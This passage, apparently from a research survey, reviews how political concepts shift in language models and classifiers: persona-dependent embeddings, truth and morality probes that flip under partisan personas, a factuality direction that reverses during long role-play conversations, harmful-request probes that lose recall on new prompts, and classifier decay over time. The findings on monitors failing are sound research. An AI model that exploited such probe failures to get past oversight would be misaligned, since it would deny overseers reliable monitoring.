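| Helpful assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.79 |

A one-sentence instruction therefore reverses the relationship. Without an instruction, the value is close to the midpoint of the two personas' values, as we would expect if the model averages the two sides' meanings by default and uses one side's meaning when asked. Alignment training that discourages the assistant from favouring a party could produce the same result. Without a persona, the model still tended to endorse liberal positions on particular issues.

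Other axes also changed with the persona. "Collective" had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with "good" and 0.35 with "strong" under the liberal persona, but was almost unrelated to either under the conservative persona. "Hard" had a similarity of 0.29 with "good" under the conservative persona and almost no similarity under the liberal one.

To see whether other models change in the same way, Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair of axes under each persona, then subtracted the conservative persona's scores from the liberal persona's. With 33 axes, this gives 528 differences per model. Across eight models from four families, the differences had an average correlation of 0.84.

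They then trained separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with about 69 million tokens (words and word pieces) per side. The differences between these two models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas. So the differences between the personas at least partly reflect how the two sides use words, and not only a quirk of one language model. The news dates from 2016 to 2020 and the rest from 2022 and 2023, so the match is with recent partisans. The two instructions also tie each ideology to its present party, so they can't show how the model would handle a conservative Democrat of the 1930s.

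The measurements come from the last position in the prompt, just before the answer, where the personas have their largest effect. When averaged over the whole prompt except the instruction, the differences had nearly the same pattern but were about half as large. Part of the change may therefore be in the answer the model is about to give rather than in its representation of the word.

### Steering and monitoring under a persona

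The changed geometry also affects steering. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed activations along one axis and measured the side effects on the model's ratings along another. For example, if "hard" is close to "good" only under the conservative persona, a push towards "hard" should make the model rate words as better mainly under that persona. Across 1,056 such combinations, the difference between the personas' geometries predicted the difference between their side effects with a correlation of 0.69. A persona's own geometry predicted its side effects best, and the opposite persona's predicted them worst.

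In the last experiment, Kozlowski and colleagues tested probes for truth and morality that they had fitted without a persona and only on uncontroversial material. The truth probes used pairs of statements based on Wikipedia articles, one true and one slightly altered to be false. The morality probes used pairs of everyday actions, such as calling in sick honestly or dishonestly. They tested three kinds of probe: a linear probe on all the activations, one on selected sparse-autoencoder features, and one built from the activations of words such as "true" and "false". Without a persona, the probes classified 94% to 99% of new uncontroversial items correctly, and they mostly stayed accurate under both personas.

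Controversial items gave very different results. For claims that liberals usually accept, the linear truth probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three kinds of probe. For actions that conservatives usually approve of, the morality probes' median probabilities of "acceptable" ranged from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

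The probes' weights were the same in every case, so the change came from the activations. On disputed questions, the "truth" probe seems to measure something closer to what the current persona would affirm. But the model rarely denied climate change even under the conservative persona, and the probes rated many conservative claims as untrue under both personas. GPT-5-mini had labeled each item in advance with the side that should endorse it.

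A check on uncontroversial items would have missed this problem almost entirely. The study didn't include a party probe like the ones Tam and Kim and colleagues fitted, so we don't know how far a persona would shift its output.

### Reversals within a conversation

An explicit instruction isn't necessary. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B through several conversations. They fitted it to yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and summarised its performance as a margin:

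margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it subtracts 2. A negative total means the direction scores false answers higher than true ones on average.

The researchers' first direction failed when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples of reversed answers. The margin then became negative even for basic science. The direction may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore fitted a new direction on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it would identify factual answers in both settings.

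They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, a chatbot described the powers of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

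In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the direction's scores swung back and forth with each change of speaker. This suggests that the activations follow the role the model is currently playing, much as they follow a political persona. Science-fiction stories in the prompt had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

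Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with another direction, fitted just before the answer and meant to push the model towards "yes". In an empty context, it did so on both sets of questions. After the chakra conversation it pushed the answers towards "no", but after the conversation about consciousness it still pushed them towards "yes". A steering vector that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. The steering direction came from a different position in the text than the factuality direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction itself controls the answers.

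There were only a few of these conversations, and none was about party politics. But a long political argument would give a model many clues about which side it was speaking for, and the persona results make a similar reversal likely on disputed questions.

### Does naming a year select a period?

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a date in the prompt can get a model to reproduce older public attitudes. It used questions that two international survey programmes had asked in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. This gave 10,360 pairs of surveys from 72 countries. Six models predicted the percentage of people who chose each answer, using prompts that differed only in the year.

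To measure change, they used a distance between two sets of answers. For a question with ordered answers, it amounts to adding up the percentages from one end of the scale and averaging the gaps between the two running totals. In Bangladesh, for instance, people rated army rule as a way of governing:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Gap in running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
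| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | – |

The average gap is about 25 points, or 0.25 on the study's scale from 0 to 1, where 0.20 or more counts as a very strong shift. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have missed the change.

In 80% to 87% of pairs where attitudes had changed at least moderately, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the same year's survey. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of these pairs. The models tended to get the direction of larger changes right but underestimated their size. Stating the year improved the predictions little overall.

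This looks more like averaging than selection, though the count of correctly separated pairs understates the models' sensitivity to dates. Suppose support for a policy rose from 30% to 50%, and a model predicts 42% for the first year and 46% for the second. The prediction moves in the right direction, but the pair counts as a failure because both figures are closer to 50% than to 30%.

The models may also lack the older attitudes. Saha and colleagues removed the questions each model answered worst when given no date, but a question could pass this filter if the model's answer matched either year. A model that had learned only the recent attitudes would pass and then fail on the older year, even if it could select well among the periods it had learned.

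Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried a stronger instruction, telling Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b to behave as if their knowledge ended on a given date. When asked to define words whose meanings had later shifted, the models succeeded 67% to 69% of the time. More elaborate prompts changed this only slightly, to between 62% and 72%.

The instruction worked less well when later events were relevant to a question but not mentioned in it. On the stricter of two measures, it succeeded 39% of the time with Llama, 51% with GPT-4o and 62% with gpt-oss. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Having it first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before that date raised the rate to 66%.

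Questions about a party realignment are probably like these harder ones. Someone who asks what a typical free trader thought about unions in 2005 doesn't mention any later change, so the model gets no cue from the question to leave out more recent associations.

### Writing like another period

A model might know how people wrote and argued in 1913 and still fail to write that way when asked. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate model, trained to estimate when a text was written, placed most of the continuations in the 21st century. Giving GPT-4o twenty example passages instead of one didn't improve the results.

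Fine-tuning did much better on this test. After training on about 2,000 passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini produced text whose estimated dates nearly matched those of the real books. But the date-estimating model probably relied on surface style, so Underwood and colleagues also asked expert readers about topics that people now understand differently. For example, Alsace was then part of Germany, and many writers blamed a fungus for beriberi, which is a vitamin deficiency. For this second test, they tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 questions and answers from the period.

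| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real one out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Book from 1905–1914 | – | 56% |

The readers found the first task difficult, and they disagreed about whether a passage was "plausible" or "anachronistic" in about a fifth of cases. Choosing the real passage from four gave results that were easier to interpret, since random guessing would pick each source 25% of the time. Readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage fairly often, but they chose the real one much more often.

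Newer models have since made the conclusion about prompting look outdated. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of who is writing and when. One asks how a nationalist Indian historian in 1922 would judge the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's real answer credits Indians with introducing Western education themselves, while one of the wrong answers, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. The model therefore has to match the writer's side as well as the period.

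For questions that require writing in a period voice, another language model scored each answer by comparing it with real and wrong ones. The researchers set the scale so that real answers would average 90.

| Model | Score for period writing | Average error in apparent date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 79 years too late |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 28 years too late |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 2 years too early |
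| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 4 years too late |

When Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of the historical setting, so that GPT-5.4 answered the right question in the wrong setting, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. This is direct evidence that a modern model selects among stored ways of writing. The descriptions combine date, nationality, genre and occupation, so the drop doesn't show how much the date contributes by itself. The best models also exaggerate, putting "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where they don't belong and making female characters too pious.

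GPT-5.4 was also one of the six models in the survey study, where stating a year had little effect. Writing a convincing paragraph requires only one voice from the period, but predicting a survey requires the proportions of every opinion in the country. Attia and Chudziak found a similar gap, in that models could identify which party emphasised an issue more but not by how much. A model could imitate a free-trade Republican from 2005 quite well and still misjudge how many Republicans favoured free trade that year.

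### Models trained only on older text

A modern model always has to suppress later usage when it represents the meanings of an earlier period. A historical language model avoids this problem because its training text stops at a chosen past date. Some projects train a single historical model, while others train several with successive cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books |
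| Talkie | 1930 | 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, patents and other sources |
| Ranke-4B | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| TiMaGPT | Every year from 2011 to 2022 | Old versions of Wikipedia pages, and news |
| ChronoGPT | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | Text available by each date |

The last two families are meant for forecasting research, because a model that has already read about a stock-market crash can't be used to test fairly whether anyone could have predicted it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes both families, along with Ranke-4B.

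Most measurements so far check whether the cutoff holds. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, who made TypewriterLM, gave several models short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how unexpected each description was:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

A byte is roughly one letter of English. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie's average rose from 1.14 to 1.61. A modern Llama model showed no such rise at either cutoff date.

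The cutoffs aren't perfect, and some of the leaks concern events that matter for party realignment. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the House of Representatives, which had apparently passed the date filter because the series began in 1789. In one run, Talkie dated the start of the New Deal to 1933, three years after the model's cutoff. Such leaks are rare. Even by a lenient standard, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of later events. But the researchers warn that leaked social values would be much harder to detect than leaked facts.

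Historical models also do worse on questions about their own period than one might expect. The conversational version of Talkie correctly dated and explained 34.5% of the earlier events, and the best version of TypewriterLM 6.2%. On *Chronologic*'s period-writing questions, the conversational Talkie scored 32.9, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score. Talkie was strongest when the test measured the probability a model assigned to the real historical answer. Modern models often assigned a higher probability to a modern-sounding wrong answer.

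A model with an early training cutoff still has to select among periods. Talkie was trained on more than a century of text, and when asked to write as if in a particular year, it sounded on average about 13 years too modern. TypewriterLM was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, when industrialisation changed the meanings of many words. When asked what "train" and "coach" meant, it described a train as cars behind a locomotive but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, although "coach" had also come to mean a railway carriage.

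These answers show that a model can average several senses of a word and still give a clear definition. A model that weights one sense at 60% and another at 40% will usually state only the first. Luo and colleagues tested only nine words, with one question each, and note that a different prompt might bring out a different sense.

### What historical models show about political views

Models trained on historical text reproduce old attitudes. Kocur warns that his Polish models, trained on text from 1800 to 1918, produce antisemitic statements. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, gives a similar warning about attitudes toward gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. These warnings are not measurements of how closely the models' views match those of their periods.

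Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who made Ranke-4B, say in *History LLMs* that models like it reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably than modern models prompted to imitate that period. This is plausible, since such a model has no later beliefs to draw on, but they give no figures there to support it.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study people rather than the model. They had 240 participants predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Those who predicted Talkie's judgements became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral. The researchers stress that this doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed. Books and newspapers overrepresent people who could get into print, which could matter a great deal for politics. A model might learn what "conservative" meant to editors and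 lawyers but not what it meant to most voters.

Nobody seems to have compared a political concept across the training cutoffs of Ranke-4B, ChronoGPT or a similar model family. The nearest precedent is *Living Machines* (2020), which fine-tuned BERT on 19th-century books from four successive periods and had each version fill the same gap in a sentence. The four versions gave different words, but the paper describes the example as hand-picked, and it was not about politics. All four versions also started from a model already trained on modern text.

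The method of Kozlowski and colleagues would suit such a comparison because a researcher could measure the similarity between two axes in each of the 2005 and 2022 versions of ChronoGPT, then compare the results without aligning the models first. If "free trade" moved from the Republican end of a party axis towards the Democratic end between the two versions, the model family would reflect the change.

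A change in a party's meaning would probably look slower across yearly models than it really was, because each model's training data can include text from all earlier years. After ten years of one usage and two years of the opposite, with equal amounts of text per year, five-sixths of the relevant text still follows the old usage. A researcher would therefore need to vary both the training cutoff and the date in the prompt to separate the effect of the newest text from that of the older text.

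## How fast do classifiers of political text go out of date?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label, such as its author's party, after training on labeled examples. Researchers measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date by training it on text from one period and testing it on text from another. A classifier that predicts politicians' parties can become no more accurate than guessing within five years, while one that predicts the star ratings of restaurant reviews barely changes in accuracy.

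### Measuring the loss per year

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, compared eight tasks, each with at least five years of data. For one of them, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to tell from a single tweet whether the US politician who wrote it was a Republican or a Democrat. Each classifier learned from one period only, and the training sets were roughly equal in size. These are the macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the first and last years:

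| Trained on tweets from | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The classifier trained on 2015 tweets scored 43 points lower on 2020 tweets than on 2015 tweets. About 13 points of that drop occurred because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify, even for a classifier trained on tweets from that year. The other 30 came from using old training data.

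How hard it is to tell the parties apart varies over time. Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, looked for the main difference in senators' word use in each Congress from 1981 to 2017, without giving their model party labels. The parties' speeches were barely distinguishable before the 1990s, then diverged quickly until about 2010.

Luu and colleagues therefore keep the test year fixed and vary the training year. Their temporal degradation score summarises the results as points lost per year. If S(s→t) is the score of a classifier trained on year s and tested on year t, then

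D(s→t) = [S(t→t) − S(s→t)] × sign(s − t)

The bracketed term is the loss from training on a year other than the test year. The sign is −1 if the training year is earlier than the test year and +1 if it is later. The degradation score is the slope of the line that best fits D across the training years, averaged over all test years.

Suppose classifiers trained on 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019 score 60, 70, 80, 72 and 62 on tweets from 2017. The losses are 20, 10, 0, 8 and 18, so the values of D are −20, −10, 0, 8 and 18. The slope is

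[(−2)(−20) + (−1)(−10) + 0 + (1)(8) + (2)(18)] / [4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4] = 94/10 = 9.4

The classifiers in this example lose about 9.4 points per year of distance. Without the sign, the losses would form a V, and the best-fitting line would be almost flat.

The score for the real tweets was 7.72 F1 points per year, the highest of the eight tasks. The score for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review was 0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The tweet score combines tests on tweets older and newer than the training data, and classifiers trained on tweets from 2020 did especially badly on tweets from 2015. In the table above, old classifiers lose closer to 6 points per year on new tweets.

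The second-fastest decline, 5.46 points per year, was in predicting whether Fox News, the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* had published an article. In both this task and the party task, the label records where a text came from. A Yelp rating depends much more on what the text says, and "delicious" is praise whoever writes it. We can infer someone's party from their support for a bill only as long as the parties keep their positions on it.

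Stance detection, the task of determining whether a post supports or opposes something, also depends on what the text says. *Mapping the Winds of Stance Dynamics using Potential Landscape Models* (2026) tested a stance classifier on hand-labelled posts from different years and found no steady trend in F1.

### The balance of the parties reversed

Luu and colleagues' data contains more than twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones from 2015, but by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained on the 2015 tweets could learn to label ambiguous tweets "Republican", which would lower its accuracy on the 2020 tweets even if neither party had changed its language.

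A rough calculation suggests that a change in which party writes most of the tweets explains only a small part of the loss. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 89% of tweets from the party that dominated its training data and 66% of tweets from the other party. If the first party still writes two-thirds of the test tweets, the macro F1 is 78, the same as for the real classifier trained and tested on 2020 tweets. If the balance reverses and nothing else changes, the F1 falls to 73. This 5-point loss compares with the 30 points that Luu and colleagues observed. A classifier that guessed the first party more often would lose more, so the change in balance could explain a larger share of the loss.

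Two of their other tasks support this. In one, they used equal numbers of articles from three news publishers in every period, yet the classifier trained on 2009–2010 scored only 52.4 on articles from 2015–2016, where a newer one scored 88.2. A large loss therefore doesn't require a change in the balance of labels. In the other task, classifying how articles framed an issue, the balance of labels shifted a lot but the degradation score was only 0.98, though those classifiers were poor to begin with and so had less room to decline.

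The mix of labels can still affect how well a classifier works on text from other periods. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained separate classifiers on 35 successive periods of Reddit posts, labelled by type of misinformation, and on 56 periods of Yelp reviews. An algorithm then grouped the periods into phases by comparing the classifiers' weights. Classifiers worked better on other periods from their own phase, and the differences between phases tracked changes in the mix of labels. The pattern was weaker for Yelp, where the mix was more stable. Some of the same-phase advantage remained after Guan controlled for the label mix and the distance in time. If political text also moves in phases, an average yearly loss in performance could hide long stable stretches and sudden breaks.

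Luu and colleagues don't try to separate changes in language from changes in the task, which they say is difficult to do. Their results show signs of both input shift and relation shift. The tweets' vocabulary changed, and classifiers did better when the training and test years shared more words (a correlation of 0.84). But shared vocabulary and accuracy would both fall with time even if neither affected the other.

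More training on unlabelled 2020 tweets, before fine-tuning on the 2015 labels, raised the score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8, while new labels raised it to 78.0. If unfamiliar words had been the whole problem, the extra training would probably have helped more. But the small gain is only weak evidence of relation shift, because a model can learn a new politician's name from unlabelled text without learning which party's members use it approvingly.

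A change of president is one likely cause of relation shift, and it poses the same risk to the feature Tam found for attacks on the administration. An attack on "the president" would usually have come from a Republican in 2015, under Barack Obama, and from a Democrat in 2020, under Donald Trump. Luu and colleagues didn't test this, but Senate speeches provide evidence of a similar reversal.

### Senate speeches from 1995 to 2014

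Sapiro-Gheiler (*Read My Lips*, 2018) predicted senators' parties from how often they used each of about 5,000 common words. He combined all of a senator's speeches from one two-year Congress, then trained four kinds of classifier on each of ten Congresses and tested every classifier on all ten. He concluded that the classifiers perform worse on speeches four or more years from their training data.

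His support vector machine, which weighs thousands of words at once, loses accuracy fairly gradually, at under two points per year. Averaging the results in his table gives 74% for tests one Congress later, 66% three later, 58% six later and 51% eight later. Each prediction used two years of a senator's speeches instead of a single tweet, and accuracy is a different measure from F1, so the slower decline doesn't show that speeches age more slowly than tweets.

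Some of the decline comes from turnover among senators. Most senators in one Congress also sit in the next, so a classifier can score well by recognising their habits of speech, and this advantage shrinks as senators leave. Sapiro-Gheiler found that two of his methods often did slightly better on neighbouring Congresses than on held-out senators from the Congress used for training.

A change of speakers can by itself make a classifier less accurate. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites earlier work in which classifiers were over 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65% accurate on tweets by ordinary users. So rates of decay measured on politicians' text may not apply to text by the general public.

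### Accuracy below 50%

Some of Sapiro-Gheiler's classifiers did worse than guessing, so reversing all their answers would have made them more accurate. This happened 42 times with decision trees, which sort senators using a short series of questions, such as whether a senator used "Iraq" more than 100 times. It happened 6 times with the support vector machine and 3 times with naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence. For the fourth method, a regression called the lasso, the count is 15 in his text but 16 in his table.

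He suggests that some words "change party". Senators in the majority might talk more about the "budget" and about how to "pass" bills, while those in the minority might say "veto" more often, especially if the president belongs to their party. He left a word-by-word test for later work, but his accuracy table supports the idea more strongly than his text does. These are the results for classifiers trained on the 104th Congress (1995–1997), when Republicans controlled the Senate:

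| Tested on | Senate majority | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105th (1997–1999) | Republican | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| 106th (1999–2001) | Republican | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| 107th (2001–2003) | Changed hands | 51.7% | 64.4% |
| 108th (2003–2005) | Republican | 77.3% | 67.1% |
| 109th (2005–2007) | Republican | 76.3% | 70.6% |
| 110th (2007–2009) | Democratic | 29.6% | 65.4% |
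| 111th (2009–2011) | Democratic | 38.9% | 47.6% |
| 112th (2011–2013) | Democratic | 42.5% | 53.9% |
| 113th (2013–2015) | Democratic | 43.6% | 50.5% |

The tree's accuracy fell only about four points between the 105th and 109th Congresses, but after the Democrats won the Senate, most of its answers were wrong. The trees scored below 50% in all 40 combinations in the table where different parties controlled the Senate in the training and test Congresses. The other two cases both involve the 107th Congress, which began with an evenly split Senate before the Democrats took control in mid-2001.

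The president's party fits the results less well. Trees trained under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, worked well on the Senate of 2003–2007, when George W. Bush was president. A tree trained on Bush's last two years was 74% accurate on Obama's first two. Steady drift doesn't fit either, because accuracy dropped for the 107th Congress and then recovered.

With about 100 senators per Congress, a classifier that guesses at random will usually score between 40% and 60%. All the below-50% results for the support vector machine and naive Bayes fall in that range, so they aren't good evidence of reversal. But 27 of the trees' results were below 40%, and the lowest was 22.5%, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

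Decision trees are also unstable, because a tree may depend on just a few words. If one of those words becomes associated with the other party, most of the tree's predictions can reverse. When classifiers trained on the 109th Congress were tested on the 110th, the tree was 34% accurate, the lasso 65%, naive Bayes 71% and the support vector machine 77%. Instability explains why the trees' accuracy changed so much, but not why their failures correlate with control of the Senate.

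The 40 reversals are not independent of one another, however, because the same senators appear in many of the tests and the Senate changed from one stable majority to another only once, in 2007. Some other change that year could have contributed to the reversals.

If X includes only the senator's words, the trees' reversal is the clearest case of relation shift among these classifiers, since the same words pointed to opposite parties before and after 2007. If X also includes which party controls the Senate, the relation may not have changed. The reversal doesn't require any word to change meaning or any party to change policy. The 108th Congress also shows that a classifier can recover without retraining when the parties return to their old roles.

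### Government and opposition in Austria

Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, found that political roles had a similar effect. They fine-tuned a German version of BERT to predict which of nine parties a speaker belonged to, using speeches from 1996 to 2018. No politician appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising individuals. When they averaged its predictions over each politician's speeches and excluded the politicians who spoke least, it predicted the right party for 88.6% of the rest.

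The classifier tended to confuse parties that had governed together. Of the 22 Social Democrats it misclassified, it assigned 19 to the conservative People's Party, and many of these had been ministers or members while the two parties were in coalition. Two speeches by the Social Democratic education minister Claudia Schmied supported all-day childcare. The classifier labelled the one about parents' freedom of choice as conservative and the one about social inequality as Social Democratic.

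Sulollari and colleagues conclude that parties sound more alike when they govern together. The People's Party was in government for the whole period, so another possible explanation is that the classifier learned the language of government and labelled it "People's Party". Either way, a party classifier partly measures who is in power. Sulollari and colleagues trained theirs on all the years together, so their results don't show how fast it would go out of date.

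### Do newer designs age more slowly?

The classifiers in these political studies differ in both design and data. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared many designs on the same datasets, none of them political. They used school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. They trained each model on all the data up to a given date, as a developer normally would, and then tested it on later data.

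The models that were most accurate on data from their own period often declined fastest. When identifying the sex of people in the portraits, image networks that pick out local details reached about 93% accuracy and then lost about 14 points on later years. A simple network started at 69% and lost 7 points. Hairstyles and clothing are useful clues within a decade, but they change. The more accurate networks still averaged 79% on later years, compared with 62% for the simple network, so a slower decline doesn't by itself make a model the better choice.

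Holzinger and Colletti also tested pretrained models whose weights stayed fixed while a small classifier learned from their output, a setup close to a linear probe. On the portraits and reviews, these models usually started out less accurate but declined more slowly. On the scientific abstracts, most designs lost about 3 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100), but two of the fixed models lost 6.5 and 7.3. Using fixed representations therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will stay accurate, even when the task is little more than recognising a topic.

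Input shift is easier to establish than relation shift because researchers can measure it without new labels. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) measured it in European Union legislation and computer science papers. Over time, the texts' terminology and other features differed more from the training data, and the model's predictions became less certain.

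Names probably account for much of this shift in political text. In *C-QUERI* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT model predicted the party of members of Congress from their questions at hearings. Without speakers' names, it scored 59.0, against a baseline of 51.5. A classifier that relies on names will need new labels as politicians come and go, unless an easier fix works. One candidate is "time vectors", which shift a model's weights towards a chosen period.

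### Large models after their training cutoff

A large language model can label political text from instructions alone, so it may not need labelled examples that go out of date, but its knowledge still ends at its training cutoff. *TiEBe* (2025) tested several large models on notable events and found that accuracy was fairly stable for 2015 to 2022, then dropped for 2023 to 2025, around the models' cutoffs. Most models also refused to answer more often about the later events. Not knowing about recent events would make new political texts harder to interpret even if no party had changed its position.

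Few tests cover political tasks on both sides of a model's training cutoff. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o to vote on draft United Nations Security Council resolutions as a particular country's representative, then split the results at the model's October 2023 cutoff.

| GPT-4o's task | Measure | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
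| Vote as one country | Accuracy | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Vote as one country | Balanced accuracy | 0.675 | 0.528 |
| Vote as one country | F1 | 0.360 | 0.376 |
| Predict whether the draft passes | Balanced accuracy | 0.816 | 0.828 |
| Predict whether the draft passes | F1 | 0.737 | 0.656 |

Most countries vote in favour of most resolutions, so a model can reach high accuracy by nearly always predicting yes. Balanced accuracy gives each type of vote equal weight, and its large drop suggests that GPT-4o got worse at predicting no votes and abstentions. But F1 rose slightly on the same votes, and in the other task balanced accuracy rose while F1 fell. The data end in 2024, so the later group of votes covers little more than a year and contains few of the rare votes that most affect balanced accuracy.

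Even if the drop is real, its cause is unclear. The resolutions may have dealt with new crises, or countries may have changed how they vote on familiar ones. GPT-4o's training data could also have included the results of the earlier votes, in which case its scores on those votes partly measure memory.

Relation shift is easiest to see when the question stays the same and the correct answer changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes such a test in medicine, where new evidence had overturned earlier conclusions. Eight large models did much worse on questions that required the up-to-date conclusion, and they often gave the old one, which was more common in their training text. A political version could ask, in the same words, which party was more likely to praise free trade in 2006 and in 2022. Neither the tweet study nor the Senate study used matched questions, so we can't tell from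 their rates of decay how much of the lost performance comes from parties changing sides.

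## Do probes and steering vectors go stale?

A probe fitted in 2023 gives the same sentence the same score in 2026, provided the model hasn't changed. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so a text x always produces the same activation f(x), and the probe applies the same arithmetic to it:

score(x) = w·f(x) + b

A probe's formula does not depend on the date, and a steering vector always adds the same numbers to an activation. Either one becomes stale, meaning that it no longer measures or produces what its label currently means, only when something else changes. That could be the text people give it, the correct label for that text, what the user means by the label, or the model itself.

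### New text

New bills and politicians can disturb the order of a probe's scores, or shift all the scores up or down together.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured both effects with probes for harmful requests. The probes for four models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on prompts like those used for fitting, but only 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from a different collection. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in the original set caught between 19% and 34% in the new one. Some of this loss may reflect different standards for what counts as harmful, because the labels in the new collection came from that benchmark's own moderation process.

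Tam's partisan probe shows a similar shift in level. *The Neutral Mask* reports average scores of 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic tweets. The study's 84 prompts averaged 0.169 in the same model, and almost all scored above zero. A typical prompt therefore scored as more Republican than the average Republican tweet, although the model's answers were balanced. Zero no longer marked the middle because the probe was scoring short sentence openings instead of tweets, not because the parties had changed.

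A steering vector is added at the same strength whatever the prompt, but its effect can vary because later layers combine it with the prompt's content. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to adopting a persona. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts. A strength that suits prompts about Obamacare may therefore be too weak or too strong for prompts about an issue that arises later.

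Steered text can also sound dated. Tam's steered model quoted Harry Reid, Anthony Fauci and Representative Mo Brooks, among others, and the same model would presumably still quote them years later.

### A change of sides in two dimensions

An invented model with two features shows what happens when a party changes its position. Feature a is support for tariffs, and feature b is support for tax cuts. At first, party R opposes tariffs and supports tax cuts, so its platform is (−1, +1). Party D's platform is (+1, −1). A probe with weights w = (−½, +½) and no constant separates them perfectly:

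R: (−½)(−1) + (½)(+1) = +1

D: (−½)(+1) + (½)(−1) = −1

Then the parties swap positions on tariffs but not on taxes. R's platform becomes (+1, +1) and D's becomes (−1, −1). The probe hasn't changed, and a positive score still means R.

| Text after the change | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's whole platform | (+1, +1) | 0 | None |
| D's whole platform | (−1, −1) | 0 | None |
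| R on tariffs only | (+1, 0) | −½ | D (wrong) |
| D on tariffs only | (−1, 0) | +½ | R (wrong) |
| R on tax cuts only | (0, +1) | +½ | R |
| D on tax cuts only | (0, −1) | −½ | D |

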